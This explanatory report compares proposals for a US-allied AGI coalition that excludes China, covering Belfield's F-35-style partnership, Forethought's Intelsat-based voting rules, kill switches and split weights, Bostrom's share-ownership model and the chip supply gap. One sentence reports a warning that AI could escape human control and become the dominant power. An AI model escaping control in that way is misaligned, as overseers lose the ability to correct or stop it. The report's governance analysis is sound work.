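# Allied AI coalitions that exclude China: one dominant power or a two-sided race?

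## What is an allied AI coalition, and what would count as one pole or two?

In an allied AI coalition, the United States and friendly governments would pool the chips, data centres, researchers and money needed for advanced artificial intelligence, and exclude China. Its advocates want the members to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Such a coalition would coordinate only part of the world, unlike older proposals for a single global authority over AI. Some advocates expect a lead so large that the members could set terms for everyone else. Critics expect China to respond with a bigger effort of its own, so that two blocs race harder than before.

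### Where the idea came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, that the leading laboratories would merge into it more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He also wanted a tight alliance of democracies behind the project, modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that secret pact, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The alliance would draw on Google DeepMind in Britain, the parts of the chip supply chain in Japan and South Korea, and the broader industrial base of NATO members. A wider circle of countries,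 including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), a paper not posted until July 2025. He considered the F-35 fighter programme a closer analogy than any scientific collaboration. The research organisation Forethought then published a plan based on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite network. According to the introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the work is unfinished and its authors do not currently plan to take it further. So the idea rests on only a forecast, a policy paper and some research notes.

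Events have not followed the forecast so far. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), by 21 May 2026 no laboratories had merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars it predicted, and no coordinated democratic coalition had formed. American export controls, which limit sales of chips and related technology abroad, had loosened. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines are in 2028 or later, so this assessment is provisional.

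### The terms of the argument

Definitions of AGI differ enough that a country could reach AGI first under one definition and still lose the race under a stricter one. RAND Europe (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks, at any level of expertise, and at lower cost than the humans who do them now.

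Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many writers expect it to follow AGI through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and so sharply speeds up its own improvement. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems help engineers produce better AI systems, which help more with the next generation. The gains can come from better software, better chips, or a greater capacity to manufacture chips. Takeoff speed is how fast this process takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. They quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement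 and production before they change anything.

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they supply. It is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one basic arithmetic operation. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, about 10,000 times as much as for GPT-2. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity. Few companies can make such chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms worldwide, whereas each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Several of the essential chip firms are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which is much of the reason for including allies. Belfield concedes that this case weakens if better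 algorithms or distributed training make giant clusters unnecessary.

A lead is the time the follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. It can shrink overnight if the follower copies the leader's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) therefore discounts any American lead by the chance that China steals the weights. A lead can also grow, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that a small early advantage compounds because better AI speeds up AI development.

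The value of a lead depends on takeoff speed. If a century of progress fits into a decade, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the ordinary pace, instead of half a year.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else if it chooses. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defines it as a position from which the holder could achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses a stricter definition, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb would fail that stricter test because it lasted only from 1945 to 1949.

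### From rival companies to a world monopoly

The least coordinated arrangement is close to the present one, in which companies compete under whatever rules their governments impose. A US national project would be more coordinated. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. An allied coalition would include several governments. A universal monopoly would be more coordinated still, with a single body that all major powers accept and that alone may develop the most advanced AI.

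Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a clear example of such a monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be one highly secure facility, and the only institution in the world allowed to train models with more than a set amount of compute. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so a model already in public use exceeded it. Signatory states would order cloud-computing providers to block larger training runs and would verify one another's enforcement. They would deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to any state that stayed out or cheated. Every country could join, and the proposal names the United States and China as possible champions. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, which dates from the run-up to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, added a "kill switch" for halting AI development or withdrawing a deployed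 model in an emergency. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open whether states would agree to the ban on larger training runs elsewhere.

An allied coalition could copy most of MAGIC's design except its reach. Members can forbid large training runs on their own soil, as they would under Forethought's plan. They can also guard their facilities and share what those facilities produce. But they have no authority over a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou, which they could influence only through offers and pressure. The coalition would therefore have to stay ahead to hold a monopoly, whereas MAGIC would hold one by treaty. If China refused to sign that treaty and the members cut off its chips, as the MAGIC proposal provides, MAGIC would itself become an allied coalition.

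Belfield argues that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has far greater military uses than particle physics and the risk of espionage is very high. Forethought judges a coalition of democracies more feasible than a United Nations project and less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. But it acknowledges that a coalition has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". Forethought leaves China out of the founding members because it presumes Washington would refuse to include it, but the founders would encourage China to join later.

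Belfield also ranked the private, national and allied options on seven properties. The allied project came first on five (legitimacy, safety, non-adversarial conduct, peacefulness and resistance to misuse), second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements. The high ranking for peacefulness depends on the assumption that Beijing would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a group that must first persuade its own members.

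### Joint projects and supply-chain blocs

Writers use "coalition" to mean either a joint project or a supply-chain bloc. In a joint project, several governments own or oversee one effort to develop AGI. In a supply-chain bloc, such as the American-led Pax Silica initiative, governments coordinate chips, minerals and export rules while their companies continue to build AI separately. Belfield keeps the two separate. His Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation, and states might have to join it before they could enter his AGI partnership.

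A state can belong to a supply-chain bloc without belonging to a joint AI project. Taiwan is the clearest case. Its company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, so a bloc that hoped to control the chip supply would need Taiwan. Yet Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding members of its proposed joint project, to improve the odds that China would take part. The difference also matters to smaller allies, because signing a declaration on minerals doesn't give a government a claim on anyone's AI model.

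A supply-chain bloc is easy to confuse with a joint development project. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes eight scenarios, including one called "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI separately in this scenario. The United States and its allies pull ahead of China, which has AGI of its own, because they adopt the technology quickly and restrict their adversaries' access to chips and data. This coalition is a supply-chain bloc whose members build nothing jointly, and the report classes the scenario as decentralised development.

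### Testing for one pole or two

In international relations, a unipolar world has one dominant power and a bipolar world has two of comparable strength. The standard examples are the 1990s and the Cold War, and Pavel and colleagues name scenarios after both. In "The New '90s", the United States leads alone. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China maintain a rough and precarious economic and military parity. These labels describe a settled balance of power, so judging a coalition that is still developing requires assessing what its rival can still do.

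The outcome is bipolar if China stays close enough to the coalition to match it or veto it, and unipolar if neither China nor any other rival can do either. China can match the coalition if it can reproduce the leading AI capabilities before the coalition has turned them into a lasting advantage. It can veto the coalition if, even with weaker AI, it can stop the coalition from using that advantage or make using it too damaging.

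Whether a rival can match the leader depends on the size of the lead combined with the speed of takeoff, and on theft. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Pavel and colleagues admit it is unclear whether technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage, since a fast follower might gain most of the benefits. They add that a follower without enough compute might never catch up.

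A veto can come from outside AI. Forethought points out that other countries could threaten war against a leading national project, or withhold essential chipmaking components, to get access to the model weights. A coalition weakens both threats because it has more military power than one country, can contain the entire chip supply chain, and turns some potential adversaries into members. China would then depend mainly on its nuclear arsenal. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues report, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even against superintelligence. If he is right, the world would still be bipolar on this test even if a coalition were years ahead in AI. However, a nuclear veto can deter an attack or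 a forced disarmament but does little to stop the coalition from growing many times richer than China.

The test also has to specify a date, because a lead of eight months may produce only a brief unipolar period. A coalition could try to prolong that period by force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* describes how the holder of a decisive advantage could stop all other AI programmes by threat or military action. Milder plans, such as the "entente" of democracies that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei favours, rely on staying ahead and bargaining from strength.

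Even if the coalition wins, its members could still compete for control within it. Forethought wants no single country to control superintelligence, and its plan includes safeguards against the United States seizing the shared data centres. If those safeguards failed, there would be one pole, but it would be the United States rather than the coalition, and the allies would have helped to build its power. Members might instead each keep a copy of the model and then fall out, which would leave several poles. Forethought's 2024 analysis of a single Western project also warns that merging the competitors would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent power, and would leave fewer independent experts able to expose the attempt. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could escape human control, in which case it might become the dominant power instead of the coalition or China.

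## How would a joint US-allied AGI project be built and governed?

Two plans describe in some detail how allies could build AGI together, and they differ most on how much control the United States would give up. Under Belfield's plan, the United States would make the decisions with advice from its allies. William MacAskill's plan for Forethought would give the allies votes, half of the data centres and a way to shut the project down. If the project won the race, these terms would determine whether the allies shared its power or had only helped to pay for American power. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative in which companies keep building AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them.

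### Belfield's partnership

The United States leads the F-35 fighter programme, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor and allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway sharing the costs. The partners belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether their firms can bid for subcontracts, and how early they get the aircraft. Belfield puts the programme's upfront cost at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of a data centre that could handle a 10²⁹ FLOP training run. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

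Belfield's AI partnership would begin with a pilot. The member governments would first agree on money, sites and company partners. Other customers would already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the partnership would commit in advance to buying the next one. It would use those chips to build a cluster and train one frontier model, which it would test for dangers before, during and after training. The cluster would probably be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard it. Belfield considered spreading it over several countries, but thought this would cost more, weaken security and make it harder to show rivals that no secret training run was under way. He cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

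If the pilot worked, the members would buy another generation of chips and build a larger cluster. They would repeat this choice every one to two years, so no government would have to commit the full sum at the start. Eventually the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, while everyone else waited for the previous generation. He would not ban companies from training frontier models, but they would have to join or settle for smaller models. He says this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and accepts that it would concentrate power and might stifle approaches that a competitive market would try.

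He wants a partnership with companies because he thinks nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the leading firms at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring lawsuits and fierce political opposition. The Defense Production Act, the law Washington would most likely use, mainly lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', so it is poorly suited to running a company that doesn't want to cooperate.

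Allies could send queries to a copy of the finished model that the partnership ran centrally, which would keep the weights in one place. Or the partnership could give the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, much as an enrichment plant ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. A licensed copy would give an ally access that Washington could not easily cut off, but it would also be another target for spies.

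Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all three risk deadlock or the US being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide and to notify or consult the others. Allies would bargain over terms before joining and could leave if they were unhappy. The right to leave gives them the most leverage at the beginning, while the project still needs their money and chips. An ally that left after the model was built would take little with it, unless it already had a licensed copy.

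American control of a joint programme can put a paying partner's deliveries at risk, as it did with the F-35. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018), the explanatory statement for that year's defence appropriations restricted funds for delivering the aircraft to Turkey, then a member of the programme.

Including allies also increases the risk of espionage. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. He thinks existing US intelligence partnerships with allies show that the risk can be managed, but security would have to be very strict. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights on five levels. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs, but no AI company had reached it when Belfield wrote in 2024. Stopping a determined state takes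 level four or five, which could mean investigating employees' finances and families, restricting their travel and having them work in windowless rooms. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research, which would reduce the lead that the partnership is meant to create.

### Belfield's ranking of the alternatives

Belfield ranks private companies, a US national project and an allied project on seven properties, and judges that the allied project would do best on five.

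| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied project | National project | Companies |
| Avoiding rivalry, conflict and misuse | Allied project | Companies | National project |
| Security | National project | Allied project | Companies |
| Feasibility | Companies | National project | Allied project |

Companies rank first on feasibility because they are already building frontier AI, but last on safety because they compete for customers and would not suffer all the harm from an accident. A national project could keep secrets best, but it would alarm other countries most and be the easiest for a government to turn against its own citizens. The allied project does well because several governments would have to know about its work and tolerate it.

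Most of the five first places in Belfield's ranking depend on the same belief, that allies would restrain Washington. His own forecast of how the partnership would make decisions weakens that belief. If Beijing knew that the allies would only be consulted, their membership would reassure it less. Belfield presents the ranking as a contribution to the debate and does not try to settle it.

### What Intelsat was

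MacAskill based his design on Intelsat because its members shared control of a valuable technology while the United States kept its lead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, recounts Intelsat's history. In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. He also wanted a network that reached developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. The first satellite launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast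 the moon landing.

The members paid for the satellites and owned them in proportion to what they had paid. The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) made COMSAT the system's manager, acting for a committee of members. Outside firms built the equipment. When bids were equal on quality, price and timing, the committee tried to spread contracts among member countries in proportion to their shares. A government could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

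Each member's votes matched its share, which was based on its expected use of the network. Negotiators estimated that use from telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60% of the votes. Existing members' shares shrank as new countries joined, but the newcomers together could hold at most 17%, so the American share would stay at about half or more.

Ordinary business needed a simple majority. Fourteen important matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, needed supporters whose votes exceeded the largest member's total by at least 12.5. Since the United States had about 60 votes, the winning side needed about 72.5. The other members together had only about 40, so no important decision could pass without the United States, which itself needed 12.5 votes from the others. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them, so at least one European government had to agree.

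The Europeans could delay some of these decisions but not block them permanently. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the required margin could fall to 8.5, which the three non-European allies could supply. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

The allies accepted American dominance of Intelsat partly because the terms were temporary. The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which the parties hoped to have in force by January 1970. These arrangements took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Washington had expected to lose influence. It wanted control over the early technical choices and assumed its technological lead would shrink anyway.

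### Where the comparison fails

Forethought lists several differences between satellites and AGI. By its figures, the AI market is already worth over $600 billion, compared with about $23 billion for satellite communications. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, and Washington controlled every launcher the members could use, whereas private companies own most AI chips. The United States also depends on foreign chipmakers as it never did on foreign satellite builders, which gives the allies more bargaining power but could slow negotiations. In 1964, by contrast, the Europeans considered a rival satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and took the best deal they could get.

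The military difference is harder to resolve. Intelsat could stay mostly commercial because armed forces built their own classified satellite networks, but an AGI that can do any cognitive work can also plan campaigns, find weaknesses in computer networks and design weapons. To address this, Forethought proposes limiting full technical access to a small group of trusted members. A member could also gain more by breaking its word. A government that seized Intelsat's satellites would have gained telephone and television circuits, while one that seized an AGI project might come to dominate its former partners.

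Temporary terms would also work differently for AGI than they did for Intelsat. Washington could promise to give up influence over Intelsat because it expected its lead to fade. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a promise if AGI makes it more dominant over time. Its draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. After five years of very fast progress, the United States might be far stronger when the allies negotiate those arrangements than it was when they joined.

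### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already exchange secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because they are essential to the chip supply chain. Forethought suggests that the democracies outside the United States form a group and then negotiate with Washington together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Other governments could buy in later, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

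The project would contract one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than hire thousands of researchers and start from nothing. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Governments could help by promising to buy huge numbers of chips, commissioning power plants and waiving building restrictions. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but considers that acceptable in return for a lead large enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

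Each member would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP on its territory without the project's approval, and to accept inspections to verify that nobody was giving the model the ability to automate a meaningful part of AI research. The rule is meant to keep an intelligence explosion inside the project. The threshold is 50 times the compute that Belfield estimated for GPT-4, and he expected training runs to pass it around 2028. The project could change the threshold later, and would probably have to lower it, since better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute.

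This is a stricter way to end competition than Belfield's, which would let companies train frontier models but deny them the newest chips. Forethought's proposal would forbid the training outright. A ban also applies to companies that have stockpiled chips, but it needs inspectors who can find every large data centre in the member countries.

Forethought thinks the United States might agree to a joint project because it would largely control the resulting monopoly. The allies would share the cost, supply researchers and promise the project first access to chips. American researchers who hesitate to work for their own government might also be more willing to join an international project. MacAskill has since become less sure that the idea is desirable. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), he gives more weight than before to the possibilities that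 AI improving its own software will have a fairly small effect and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe. Either would weaken the case for such a large intervention.

### Counting the votes

Each member's votes would be proportional to its share of ownership in the project. The United States would receive 52%, enough to make any ordinary decision alone, since these need only a simple majority. The other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the project's rules on training and do not attack its members. Later buyers could take the remaining 23%.

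Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If governments buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the 100 votes and needs 15 more. The eight other founders have exactly 15 in total, so Washington would need all of them, or some of them together with other countries.

But companies may buy the later shares too, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of the vote, enough to pass a major decision alone. The US would no longer need allied votes for major decisions once companies held 22% of the equity, because 52% is exactly the required two thirds of the remaining 78%.

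The American share of the votes could be larger still. The draft treaty attached to the plan lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing would hold equity but have no vote. If none of the reserved 10% voted, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for Washington to reach two thirds.

| Who votes | Voting points | American share of votes |
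|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with governments buying the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies buy the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies buy the whole 23% and the reserved 10% has no votes | 67 | 77.6% |

The problem could arise on the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares had no votes, the United States would begin with at least 67.5% of the votes, and the early decisions include which company should build the AGI.

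The main plan would prevent the United States from making major decisions alone by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Washington would therefore need five allies, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only a two-thirds majority of votes. It also classes amendments to the treaty as major decisions. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could decide alone when to release a model, which countries count as being in good standing, and how to rewrite the treaty. The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress, but it would remove the allies' last formal check.

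The Intelsat rule of 1964 would have avoided this problem. It set the number of votes needed to pass a decision at 12.5 more than the largest member held, so the United States always needed 12.5 votes from other members, however large its own share became.

### Kill switches and split weights

Voting rules only work if members follow them, and the United States could wait until the project has built AGI and then take over the data centres. Forethought therefore proposes two physical safeguards, neither of which is in its draft treaty.

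The project would place half of its compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The plan does not specify whether one government could use them alone. If it could, a dispute with a single ally, or a hacker who broke into that ally's system, might halt the whole project. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept the switches. His milder alternative, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, gives each founder a fixed share of the chips and the ability to destroy its own. A betrayed ally could then keep its chips from the United States but could not shut down the American chips.

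Bostrom describes a version that would stop one country from acting alone. Several foreign governments would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres. The machines would run only while enough messages kept arriving. With nine key-holders and a minimum of four messages, for example, six governments would have to stop sending messages to shut the machines down. A government that wanted to seize the machines would have to change the hardware so that the chips no longer checked for messages, because cutting the connection would shut them down. Whoever controlled the building might be able to make that change.

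The other safeguard protects the model weights. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt them and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in cryptography. A computer hides the key *s* in a formula with five random numbers:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

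Each founder receives one point on this curve. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the formula and recover the key, *s*. If the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number, five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders together learn nothing about it.

The mathematics of splitting the keys is sound, but it protects the model only while it is stored. To run the model, a data centre has to load the weights into its chips, and in most systems it must decrypt them first, which gives whoever controls the data centre a chance to copy them. Split keys also could not stop the United States from training another model with its own chips and researchers. Washington may dislike the arrangement too, because although it could veto any major decision in a vote, any six of its eight partners could combine their keys and unlock the weights without it.

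### Stopping a dangerous training run

Both plans focus on relations between governments and give much less detail on who inside the project could halt a dangerous training run. Belfield calls for thorough testing, and Forethought calls for a scaling policy that members would approve by a two-thirds vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives more detail, but it is about a project that the US government runs alone.

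She would have technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The project would pause at fixed checkpoints until its staff had made the case that continuing was safe. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would approve or reject new training runs, and Congress would give its decisions legal force. Teams separate from those building the model would also audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe.

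For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other top officials to grave threats. In its first year, it cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An allied project would need all this, and its members would also have to decide whether an alarm went to nine capitals at once or to Washington first, and which legislature gave the board its authority. These questions are simple to answer in Belfield's version, because the United States would host and guard the cluster. Under Forethought's plan, a slow vote could be dangerous in an emergency, so the members would need to let someone stop the machines without waiting for them to meet.

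### Bostrom's alternative: shares in AI companies

Bostrom thinks treaties and new organisations may take too long if AGI is near. In his "open global investment" model, companies develop AGI under the host government's safety rules, and investors around the world can buy their shares. There could be several such companies or a single official one, which would probably be American. Governments could help the official company get ahead by subsidising it and making advanced chips harder for its competitors to obtain.

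The company could separate ownership from control by issuing shares with different voting power. In one illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote, a second class ten, and a third class 1,000, though all pay the same profit. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the company could reserve the most powerful shares for key parties. The model does not have to exclude China, since rivals could also invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for each country. But Bostrom notes that Washington could offer the 1,000-vote shares to countries that joined its export restrictions, which would link membership in a supply-chain bloc to voting power in the company.

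Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than a US national project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own something equally and everyone else owns none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a purely American project scores about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still extremely unequal. He does not calculate a figure for a project with nine founders.

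His strongest argument is speed. The companies, investors and laws already exist, and private money would reduce the need for government funding. A LessWrong overview, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, estimates that his model would take months to set up, compared with years for an Intelsat-style project, though many entries in its comparison are the compilers' own judgements. Intelsat itself took two years from the act of Congress to the signed agreement. Belfield's partnership would be slower because its members would have to negotiate, wait for the next generation of chips and complete a pilot before it could grow. He expects that building such institutions may take years or decades.

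Bostrom also argues that American law protects foreign shareholders better than it protects foreign governments. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. The Constitution, by contrast, requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it. Wealthy and powerful Americans who held shares would also have reasons to oppose a seizure.

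A right to compensation protects an ally's money better than its influence. If Washington took over an AGI company and paid a fair price, the foreign owners would have cash but no vote on what the AGI did next. Compensation can also come late. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court did not uphold an award until 1980. Bostrom also acknowledges that American governments have used emergency powers to freeze or seize foreign assets during security crises.

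The forum critics doubt that Washington could credibly promise to leave such a company alone. One of them, Wei Dai, objects that the model would reward the founders and early investors who made AI more dangerous. Bostrom replies that investors worldwide still trust American financial commitments enough to buy US government bonds, and that governments could tax very large gains more heavily.

Allied governments might still see an Intelsat for AGI as more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and they could keep their share of its profits out of reach of American taxes. Bostrom thinks a company could begin under ordinary corporate law and governments could later add pledges, shared control of its data centres and eventually a treaty, so the allies wouldn't have to choose between the two models at the outset.

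## How much of a lead would pooling and denying chips give?

Denying China chips would do more to put a coalition ahead than pooling its members' resources. American companies already buy from the most important allied suppliers, so a formal pool would add little to their computing power. But China cannot yet replace the Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory used to make the best AI chips. In theory, this gives the United States a lead of more than a year, but the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind the best public American models in December 2026.

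### Who holds each part of the supply chain

The United States dominates chip design. In mid-2026 Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Huawei is China's strongest chip designer. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

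Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that the first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch for this restriction. (Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have comparable machines of its own until after 2030.

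Taiwan leads in fabrication. TSMC makes most of the leading American-designed chips there, though it now makes some in the United States. SMIC, China's top chipmaker, has to use older machines that expose the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030.

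AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia will use 52% of the world's supply in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, devoted only 5,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. One industry forecast puts that figure at 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Until then, memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else.

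American companies also have most of the money and data centres. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025. Goldman Sachs projected that the ratio would rise to nine to one by 2027. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get enough chips.

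China is far ahead in energy. Chhabra told the senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It also keeps 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15% more. A power shortage could therefore leave American chips idle, and allies with spare electricity could help by hosting data centres.

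Neither side has a clear advantage in talent. China produces far more science and engineering graduates, while the United States attracts researchers from around the world, including many from China. Google DeepMind in Britain is probably the largest group of AI researchers that an ally could bring to a coalition, but an American company already owns it.

The allies' most important contributions are therefore chipmaking machines, fabrication and memory, all of which American firms can already buy. A coalition would make those supplies more secure for the United States without greatly increasing them. It would also commit the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to keep withholding them from China. Washington cannot withhold them as effectively alone, because a Chinese chipmaker that lost an American supplier could turn to an allied one.

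### The compute gap with China

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), an essay on competition with China, cited McGuire's estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the speed of each chip. He was deliberately generous to Huawei, assuming that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice its own reported target, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. If Huawei made half as many chips each year, the figures would be under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

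In a newer estimate based on how much memory Huawei can obtain, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce slightly less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%.

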